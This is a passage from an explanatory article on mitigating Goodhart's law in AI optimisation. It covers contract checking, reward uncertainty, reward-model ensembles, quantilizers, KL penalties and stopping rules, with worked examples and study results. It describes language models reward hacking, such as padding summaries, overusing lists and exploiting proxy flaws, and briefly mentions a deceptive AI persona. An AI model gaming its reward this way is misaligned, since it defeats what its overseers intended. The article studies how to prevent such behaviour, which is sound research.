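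Huang and colleagues developed a more systematic check. They run a correct program, change its outputs to wrong ones, and measure how many the contract rejects. In their example, where the program finds the largest number in a list, the weak contract rejected one of four wrong outputs, and a version that required the result to be in the list rejected three. The method needs a correct program, which designers often have for software but not for human values.

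Checking for leaked answers means looking at the definitions a contract relies on. If one of them calculates the answer, as in the farm problem, the task can't show whether a model can find the answer itself. Dafny lets programmers mark a definition as usable only in proofs, so a program can't call it, but a model can still copy the formula. Leakage does little harm if the only aim is a correct program, but it matters when developers use the task to train a model or measure its skill.

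A second formalisation, written independently, can expose what the original left out. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts that language models had written for Rust programs with reference contracts. One program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its contract fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to be in the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would have accepted [9]. Only 42.3 percent of the generated programs that passed verification raised no flags in further checks for vacuity, sample inputs and outputs, and agreement with the reference.

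A flagged generated contract may still be correct. The verifier may have failed to find a proof that the two contracts are equivalent, or the reference may be wrong. Screening picked out 61 of the 762 reference contracts for review, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. After one of these was repaired, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had disagreed with it were equivalent to it. Two formalisations can also share a mistake if the same person or model writes both. SpecGuard hides the tests from the agent that writes the specification, but the same model plays every role in a run, so it could misread an ambiguous phrase the same way twice.

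All these checks compare a specification with something else someone has written. Only the people who want the result can say whether the specification matches what they meant, and reading one takes time. The median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, which uses real software projects. Ammann hopes that AI can help by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions for people to consider. A reader might not notice that a contract meant to require the largest number in a list also allows the sum, but would see the mistake at once if shown the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and the answer 14.

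## Building uncertainty about values into the objective

A specification can pass every available check and still contain a mistake. Designers can allow for this by giving the system several objectives they might have meant and having it consider all of them when choosing a plan. Whether this keeps the true objective, V, from falling depends on how the system combines the candidates and on whether any of them is free of the mistake.

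### Average, worst case and penalty

Suppose the candidate objectives are U₁, U₂ and so on, and pᵢ is the probability that Uᵢ is what the designers meant. The system could rate a plan x by

- the average, Σ pᵢ Uᵢ(x);
- the worst case, minᵢ Uᵢ(x);
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, Σ pᵢ Uᵢ(x) − λ · Var[Uᵢ(x)].

The average is ordinary expected utility. The worst-case rule ignores the probabilities, so a low score under one candidate is enough to reject a plan. In the third rule, λ sets how much disagreement between candidates counts against a plan.

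Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of one formula:

−τ · log( Σ pᵢ e^(−Uᵢ(x)/τ) ).

This formula gives the plan's average rating after an imaginary adversary has shifted probability towards the candidates that rate it lowest, plus a penalty of τ for each nat of KL divergence from the original probabilities. The adversary chooses the shift that minimizes this total. If τ is very large, the adversary changes almost nothing and the result is close to the original average. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the worst case. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the average minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2τ).

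Hahami and colleagues also use a standard way of treating decisions as Bayesian inference to derive a version with the signs reversed, in which disagreement raises a plan's rating. Uncertainty about the objective therefore does not automatically make a system cautious, and designers have to add the caution themselves.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers candidate reward functions from the one a designer wrote, treating it as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it.

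In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps with dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward doesn't score lava sensibly, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

Inverse reward design assumes that people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they had in mind. The probability that a candidate R is the true reward is then

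P(R | written reward) ∝ P(R) · e^(β · R(training behaviour)) / Z(R).

Here R(training behaviour) is the average score, under R, of the robot's behaviour in training when it follows the written reward. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(R) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so the formula compares the designer's choice with the alternatives.

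Since the training maps contain no lava, candidates that differ only about lava predict the written reward equally well and keep the probabilities they had before. The robot becomes fairly sure about grass but stays unsure about lava.

In an invented example for comparing the rules, the robot gains 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight steps and avoids it. The robot considers three equally likely values for a square of lava.

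| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidates drives through the lava, just as it would without uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, averaging over rewards gives the same plan as using the mean reward. The robot would avoid the lava only if the candidates, on average, made lava bad enough. A robot using the worst-case rule takes the detour, as does one using the penalty rule with any λ above 0.015.

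Rewards have no natural zero point, and the worst-case rule's choice can also depend on where designers put it. If they measure every score relative to the direct route, that route scores 0 under all three candidates, while the detour scores 16, −4 and −24, so the rule now picks the direct route through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing plans with typical behaviour in training, perhaps because their test maps resembled the training maps.

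"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grids by measuring how often a robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. With sensors that identified each terrain, robots using inverse reward design and a worst-case rule reliably avoided lava, while robots that took the reward literally did not. The method also helped in a version closer to reward hacking, where one sensor read lava as grass and another read it as the target. The robot headed for a target on which both sensors' readings agreed.

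In a harder test, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked about as well when the designer's reward was a linear function of those measurements. When the reward relied on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because the classifier had often labelled lava as something familiar before the robot reasoned about it.

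Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better. The method also needs a correct description of the training setting and a reasonable model of how designers make mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires of the candidates themselves only that someone can assign them prior probabilities and update these approximately. But if no candidate comes close to what the designer wants, the evidence can only identify the least bad one.

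### Is Bayesian uncertainty enough?

Stuart Armstrong has argued that a system can escape Goodhart's law if its probabilities fully reflect its designers' uncertainty. Armstrong thinks human values probably behave like a soft minimum of many features, so a very high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. A system built on this assumption, but uncertain which features matter, would keep all of them at a reasonable level.

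Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied that this works only if the prior is good enough, and that nobody has shown what "good enough" means. A weighted average of somewhat wrong objectives is itself somewhat wrong, so if such objectives are dangerous to optimise, the average is too. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. Without that assumption, a learner's estimates can repeatedly turn out too high without being corrected. Demski even withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves the regressional form of Goodhart's law, where a high score is partly luck.

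In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the system's choice depends heavily on its prior. The flawed plan has a proxy score of 20, and the best of the others scores 10. Suppose the system assigns probability p to the flawed plan really being worth −100, and otherwise takes its score at face value. The plan's expected value is then 20 − 120p, which is below 10 if p is more than about 8 percent. A system that started with a 10 percent probability that an extraordinary score is wrong would therefore reject the flawed plan, while one that used the overall error rate of 1 in 1,000 would expect 19.9, choose the plan, and get −100. The designers couldn't learn which figure to use by checking ordinary plans.

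Even if the right objective is on the list, the system may ignore it. Suppose the right objective has a probability of 40 percent and a rival has 60 percent, and both give scores from 0 to 10. A compromise plan that scores 5 on each averages 5. A plan that scores 0 on the right objective and 10 on the rival averages 6, so the system chooses it and completely sacrifices what people want. Demski roughly estimated that the right objective needs more than half the probability to guarantee that the system takes it into account at all. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would rule out this trade, because the second plan would then score zero, but Demski expected that rule to have problems of its own.

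One commenter objected that a sensible system would check with a person before carrying out a plan that any plausible candidate strongly disapproved of. Demski agreed that the system would investigate, but only until further questions were not worth the effort or people could not answer them. It would then optimise whatever mixture of candidates was left. The remaining candidates disagree most about unusual plans, which are also likely to have the highest average scores.

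*AISC team report*, from a 2023 project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives reasons for and against this approach. It shows that if a system has ideal beliefs about V and the proxy's errors, the plan with the highest expected V is, on average, worth exactly what the system expects. In one simulation, where some proxy scores were much noisier than others, expected V peaked at moderately high scores and then fell back towards the average, because an extreme score mostly indicated a large error. A system with the right beliefs would choose the moderately high scores. But a real system only has an estimate of those beliefs, so when it maximises expected value under that estimate, it is again optimising a proxy. Adding beliefs about how wrong the estimate might be leads to the same problem, because those beliefs are also estimates.

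Armstrong accepted in the discussion that the right objective has to be among the candidates, and that extra uncertainty reduces the problem but may not remove it. There is therefore little disagreement about the mathematics, and the remaining dispute is over whether anyone can write a broad enough prior. Demski's doubts about this seem better supported, since the mistakes that matter most are ones the designers haven't imagined. Under a weaker requirement suggested in the same discussion, the candidates needn't include people's actual values, as long as every plan those values would rule out is also ruled out by at least one candidate. This works under a worst-case rule but not under an average, because averaging doesn't let a single candidate rule out a plan.

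### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove results about an idealised agent that plans for the worst case. The agent considers an infinite list of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95 percent. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. The agent can also let a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, choose its next action. It tends to do so when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than its own cautious plan.

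Take any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − ε / (c · w),

where ε is the share of its beliefs that the agent ignores, w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c is a constant that depends on E.

The proof uses a twin of the true world model that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. The agent cannot distinguish the two from what it sees before E, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction, c, of the true model's probability. If ε is small enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to describe E in advance or even recognise it as a catastrophe.

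This would cover many kinds of specification gaming. In the boat race, no human player circled the lagoon for points, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent that learned from human players would probably not have started doing so. However, the guarantee would not apply if even one human player had tried it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee allows the agent to ignore at most one part in 100 billion of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter reply that designers could first have the mentor act alone for a long time, which should make the true model much more probable.

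The theorem also assumes that the true world is on the agent's list, the assumption that worried Demski. Cohen and Hutter can make the list large enough to include every world a computer could simulate, but then nobody can compute what the agent would do. The theorem requires that a program can detect E within set limits on time and memory. The mentor must be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't limit what happens when the mentor acts.

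Despite its pessimism, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor in the long run, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to favour the better one. These results hold in the limit, though, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to get there.

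### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, developers can train several reward models separately and use this *ensemble* as a practical substitute for a list of possible values. If one model has a flaw that the others lack, its scores will differ from theirs on answers that exploit the flaw.

Suppose the system choosing among the 1,000 plans has three proxies, all of which score the 999 ordinary plans correctly. It picks the flawed plan whenever that plan's combined score is above 10.

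| Scores for the flawed plan | Average | Worst case | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, −100, −100 | −60 | −100 | −380 |
| 20, 6, 6 | 10.7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 20, 20, 6 | 15.3 | 6 | 11.0 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If only one of the three proxies has the error and the other two scores reflect the full damage, every rule for combining the scores avoids the plan. If the other two scores are only mediocre, averaging fails. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one proxy doesn't share the error. When all three share it, their scores agree perfectly, and no way of combining them can help.

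Real reward models could be anywhere in this table. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, but trained five small proxies instead of one. The five had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the gold model's judgements to imitate disagreement between human raters.

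Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The worst-case and penalty rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging did when the judgements were noisy. Compared with a typical single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent without noise and up to 75 percent with it. Under reinforcement learning, the same two rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small penalty on KL divergence to eliminate it. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

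Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, like those of Coste and colleagues.

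The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including about answers that the others scored poorly. When the task was summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the original model's. It scored the chosen summary higher 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3 percent when an ensemble with shared pretraining had, and 90 percent when an ensemble with separate pretraining had.

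Eisenstein and colleagues then found five flaws that even the more diverse ensembles missed. When the model acted as a helpful assistant, it wrote roughly 50 percent of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague statement is less likely to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

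The two studies are reasonably consistent. The noise in Coste and colleagues' study consisted of random flips, which don't bias reward models towards any particular mistake. But human raters share tastes, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every model trained on their judgements can learn the same exaggerated version. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other rules. This is less surprising when models share errors, because a single model's mistakenly low score still lowers the result, while errors common to all the models go uncorrected.

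Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that training on a large enough ensemble of reward models comes as close as desired to training on the true reward if the members' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the members share errors. When errors are shared, the benefit of adding members shrinks quickly. Suppose each score contains a shared error and an individual error, both with a standard deviation of 1. The total error has a standard deviation of 1.41 for one model, 1.10 for the average of five and 1.005 for the average of 100, and adding more models can't bring it below 1.

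### Newer uncertainty penalties

Recent work mostly tries to measure uncertainty better or to make more use of it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among models with disagreement among human raters. The agent divides the estimated value of each action by

1 + λ(α·σ_model + β·σ_human),

where the two σ terms are the standard deviations of the models' estimates and the raters' scores. Unlike a subtracted penalty, this can't turn a positive value negative.

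Singha tested the method on small grids where the goal gave a reward of 10 and certain trap squares gave 4, although they were bad for the true objective. On the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6 percent less than a standard learning agent, which visited them about 4,290 times. Several established methods for cautious learning made no difference. On a smaller grid, trap visits fell from 16 per episode to 13.5 when the agent estimated the uncertainty without acting on it, to 9 when it discounted for rater disagreement alone, to 4 when it discounted for model disagreement alone, and to about zero when it discounted for both.

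These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the raters were simulated, and Singha made one of them five times as erratic on trap squares as elsewhere, so the raters' disagreement indicated where the traps were. Real raters who all liked the traps would have produced no such signal. The agent also seems to have achieved little else. On the largest grid, its average reward was 1.2, while walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8 points. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, the same as it would have got by wandering until time ran out.

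Better estimates of uncertainty would help every rule in this section. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 percent. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares existing uncertainty-aware reward models and examines how design and training affect the quality of their estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which uses the errors on held-out examples to set a margin of error for each score. The method gives unreliable scores less influence in training. The paper reports better-calibrated reward models and less reward hacking on three sets of preference data. However, such margins are trustworthy only for answers like the held-out ones, and optimisation produces answers increasingly unlike them.

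*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) doesn't rely on disagreement between trained models. Let h be a list of numbers that describes an answer inside the reward model, and let Σ record how those numbers vary across the data used to fine-tune the language model. The method considers every change to the reward model that would hardly affect its scores on that data, and assumes the worst of them. This subtracts a penalty proportional to

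√(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

which is large for answers with features that the data rarely contained. The reasoning is the same as in the lava example, where rewards that agreed in training could differ about anything new. Such a penalty could catch the flawed plan even when all three proxies gave it 20, provided that the plan looked unusual.

Some of the flaws that Eisenstein and colleagues found might not look unusual enough to trigger a penalty. About 8 percent of the answers in their human data were already lists, so no single list would stand out. The change was in how often the model wrote lists, which a penalty calculated one answer at a time can't measure.

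## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

Designers can also accept that the proxy is flawed and limit how hard the system searches for high scores. Goldilocks' Law, the theorem by Marklund and colleagues, shows that a limited amount of optimisation can do good, but it doesn't show how much to allow. Designers could set the limit in advance, or start optimising and stop in response to some signal.

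### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the first kind of limit in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). A *quantilizer* ranks the actions the baseline policy might take by their proxy scores, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the baseline's relative probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer that chose from the top 10 percent of what a human trader might do could still cause a crash, but at most ten times as often as the trader.

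This limit holds because picking from the top fraction q makes each option there 1/q times as likely as before and rules out everything else. (An option on the boundary gets something in between.) So for every option x,

π_q(x) ≤ π₀(x) / q.

Let c(x) = U(x) − V(x) be the harm that the proxy overlooks, and assume that it's never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all options gives

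average c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average c under the baseline.

Nobody needs to know what the harm is or which options cause it.

Taylor also proved that if designers know only the average of the overlooked harm under the baseline, no policy that guarantees the bound above has a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates this result. All of the harm might come from a single option, so a policy that guarantees the bound can't make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline. The policy with the highest average proxy score gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as this cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does. Designers who know more about where the harm lies may be able to do better.

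In the example of 1,000 plans, best-of-n sampling gives similar results:

| Method | Chance of the flawed plan | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random plan from the top 10% | 1% | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Best of 10 | 1.0% | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 10% | 11.0 | −1.0 |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 10.9 | −0.6 |
| Random plan from the top 0.1% | 100% | 20 | −100 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 16.3 | −60 |

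Best-of-n resembles quantilization because it can only choose an option it has drawn, and the chance of drawing an option in n tries is at most n times its chance in one. It therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, though its average proxy score is a little lower than that quantilizer's. It's also much easier to run, because nobody has to work out where the top 10 percent begins.

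### Problems with the baseline, q and repeated choices

Multiplying the baseline's average harm by ten is acceptable only if that harm is tiny. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about using language models as the baseline, says that nobody knows how to write down a distribution of actions that is reliably safe. The natural substitute is a model trained on human text and prompted to describe what a good person would do, but the model might imitate someone who only thinks they are good. A smaller q also favours more capable characters, who may be more dangerous and could include a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. It also requires more samples, about a million to pick from the top millionth.

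One reply under the post is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of optimiser when the baseline really is safe and the task doesn't need a very small q, and that they were never meant to make such models safer. This defence is reasonable, but it restricts the method to tasks that the baseline already does well fairly often.

The assumption that c is never negative also matters. Suppose some of the baseline's options do 100 units more harm than the proxy shows, and equally many do 100 units more good. The baseline's average error is zero, but if a quantilizer's top fraction includes only the harmful options, the beneficial ones no longer offset their harm. Carey proves that if the overlooked benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only an exact copy of the baseline has any guarantee.

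Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by training them to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a standard learning agent leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball agent earned points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers achieved more of the true objective than the standard agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task, so it was a poor guide to where the method would help. As Carey notes, a real quantilizer learns from a limited sample of the baseline and only approximates the ideal policy.

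Choosing q is also difficult. In the 1,000-plan example, the best value is about 15 percent, which gives an average V of 8.5, and any q below about 2 percent does worse than picking at random. Designers could calculate this if they knew the baseline's average overlooked harm, here 0.12. But if they estimated that harm from a small random sample that missed the flawed plan, they would get zero and conclude that a smaller q is always better.

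The bound can also become useless when a system makes many choices in a row. Suppose the baseline takes a risky step one time in ten, and disaster follows only if all ten steps in a run are risky. The baseline then causes disaster once in ten billion runs. If the risky steps score highest on the proxy, a system that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.1 causes it every time. Over ten choices, the bound weakens by a factor of 10¹⁰. This worst case requires harm that depends on the combination of steps. If each step did separate harm, the total would still be at most ten times the baseline's.

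The standard reply is to rank whole ten-step plans and pick from the top 10 percent, which restores the factor of ten but gives up most of the optimisation. If each step's proxy score is spread evenly from 0 to 10, choosing step by step averages 95 out of 100, while choosing among whole plans averages about 66. Designers would also need to trust the baseline's distribution over entire plans, not just single steps.

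### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised harder. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of these pairs.

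Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the baseline. They found that two simple curves fit the gold score, one for each way of optimising against a proxy:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α is roughly how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it still held up to n = 60,000.

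The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The whole gain is lost at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict. Halving β with α unchanged doubles both the highest gold score and the distance at which it occurs. A peak at 2 nats, or the best of about 19 answers, would move to 8 nats, or the best of about 8,100. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

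A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Because the gold model stood in for people, the experiment couldn't measure any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

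A later survey by Wang and colleagues describes a similar decline under direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to exploit. It also reports that retraining reward models on fresh human judgements slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains. Gao and colleagues' formula similarly predicts that k rounds of retraining over a fixed total distance d add βd · log k to the gold score, so going from eight rounds to sixteen adds only as much as going from one to two.

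The main gap in the original study was a formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If designers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

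where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits what any policy can gain by moving a distance K from the baseline. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest, and the best of m normal draws improves only with the square root of log m. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

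They advise letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. They tested this prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Logarithmic growth explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation and fit better than linear or square-root growth.

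Setting the limit this way is useful when a proxy is wrong because data is scarce. The model allows for random mistakes in the labels, but not for a preference that all the raters share, such as the one for longer summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found. More comparisons from the same raters would raise the recommended limit without removing the error this preference causes.

### A geometric rule for stopping

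*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that doesn't require observing V during optimisation. It represents each policy by its visit counts, as Skalse and colleagues do. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward are each a direction in that space. An optimiser first moves straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a face, it slides along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

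Suppose designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If the optimiser is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be as much as φ + θ away from its direction of travel. Once that total exceeds 90 degrees, the next step might lower V. The optimiser should therefore stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ · (size of the proxy reward),

where the size is the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. With θ at 30 degrees, for example, it should stop when a step earns less than half of that gain.

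Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule on 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, rewards and settings. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of them. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation when any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. It therefore suits tasks where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

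The guarantee depends on the angle θ. If designers overestimate it, they stop optimising too soon and lose some reward, but if they underestimate it, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. The estimate has to cover situations that the baseline rarely reaches, because an optimiser is likely to find the proxy's mistakes there.

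### Finding the hacking threshold

With best-of-n sampling, designers can look for the best n directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use *hacking threshold* for the point after which the true reward declines. Their main theorem is that, as n grows, the average true reward only rises, only falls, or changes direction once.

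The theorem as stated is too broad, because it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.59 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 3, 0.71 at n = 25 and 0.37 at n = 100, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises. That is plausible for a proxy that is reliable except at the top, but designers have to check it.

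Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, starts from a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and lets r(u) be the true reward at that rank. It then finds the n for which

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the average true reward changes with n, so it's zero at the peak.

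They tested the approach on answers from a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning n found the peak. When optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, the best choice was not to optimise at all. But the data included true scores for 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, far more than human raters could supply. Designers with fewer scores may miss rare errors. If the scores in the 1,000-plan example left out the flawed plan, HedgeTune would find no peak and would recommend raising n without limit.

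### What could tell the user to stop?

The proxy score keeps rising after V has started to fall, so it can't show on its own where V peaks. Each of these methods also needs information about V, whether a bound on the angle, a count of unbiased comparisons or a set of true scores.

Neth's proposal, "chill optimization", requires only that people have an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse. They build the best proxy they can, optimise it until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, because V might fall from the first step, but people wouldn't keep optimising while things got worse.

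Neth himself doubts that people can always tell when the optimisation is doing harm. The harm may come late or involve things they can't measure. V might fall because of a natural disaster while the optimisation is helping, and unrelated improvements could presumably hide the damage it does. The system must also let people switch it off.

When harm is rare but severe, it is especially hard to see whether average V is rising or falling. In the 1,000-plan example, moving from best-of-10 to best-of-20 lowers average V from 8.0 to about 7.4. But someone who inspected 20 plans chosen by best-of-20 would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no flawed plan. The plans they saw would mostly look better than before, so they would probably carry on.

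An independent judge can be much more useful if it examines the plans that strong optimisation selects instead of typical plans from the baseline. A set of 20 random plans has a 2 percent chance of including the flawed one, compared with 86 percent for a set of 20 plans each chosen by best-of-100. Designers who intended to use only best-of-10 could therefore search harder in a trial to find the proxy's errors. They would have to inspect those plans before anyone carried them out, and the judge would have to recognise the flaw on sight.

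## Penalising departure from a trusted baseline

Designers can penalise the system for moving away from its baseline policy, instead of stopping optimisation at a calculated point. Language model developers commonly do this during training by subtracting a penalty from the proxy score. They hope the proxy is reliable for behaviour like the baseline's and fails mainly elsewhere. Whether this works depends on how large the proxy's errors can get, how the penalty measures distance, and whether the baseline is trustworthy.

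### A price for every nat

The usual objective is

average U − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the price, in points of proxy score, of moving one nat from the baseline. The best policy under this objective multiplies each option's baseline probability by an exponential of its score:

π(x) = π₀(x) · e^(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Goldilocks' Law uses the same formula with λ = 1/β. If two options are equally likely under the baseline and one scores β points more than the other, it ends up about 2.7 times as likely.

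In the 1,000-plan example, β = 10 corresponds to the earlier setting of λ = 0.1, which gave an average V of about 5.4. But that result depends on the flawed plan scoring 20. The table shows what happens if the same plan scores higher and nothing else changes.

| Proxy score of the flawed plan | Chance of choosing it | Distance from baseline (nats) | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.04 | 5.4 |
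| 40 | 3.1% | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| 80 | 63% | 3.7 | −61 |
| 200 | Over 99.99% | 6.9 | −100 |

Choosing the flawed plan every time moves the policy log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the baseline, which incurs a penalty of 69 points. The penalty doesn't depend on the plan's score, so a large enough error in that score always outweighs it.

Designers who know that no plan can really be worth more than 10 could count every higher score as 10. The flawed plan then only ties with the best of the others. With β = 1, the system picks the flawed plan about 1 percent of the time and gets an average V of 7.9, compared with about −99.5 at the same β without the cap. But the cap doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe. As β approaches zero, the system becomes equally likely to pick either of the two top-scoring plans, and the average V falls to −45.

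### Heavy-tailed errors

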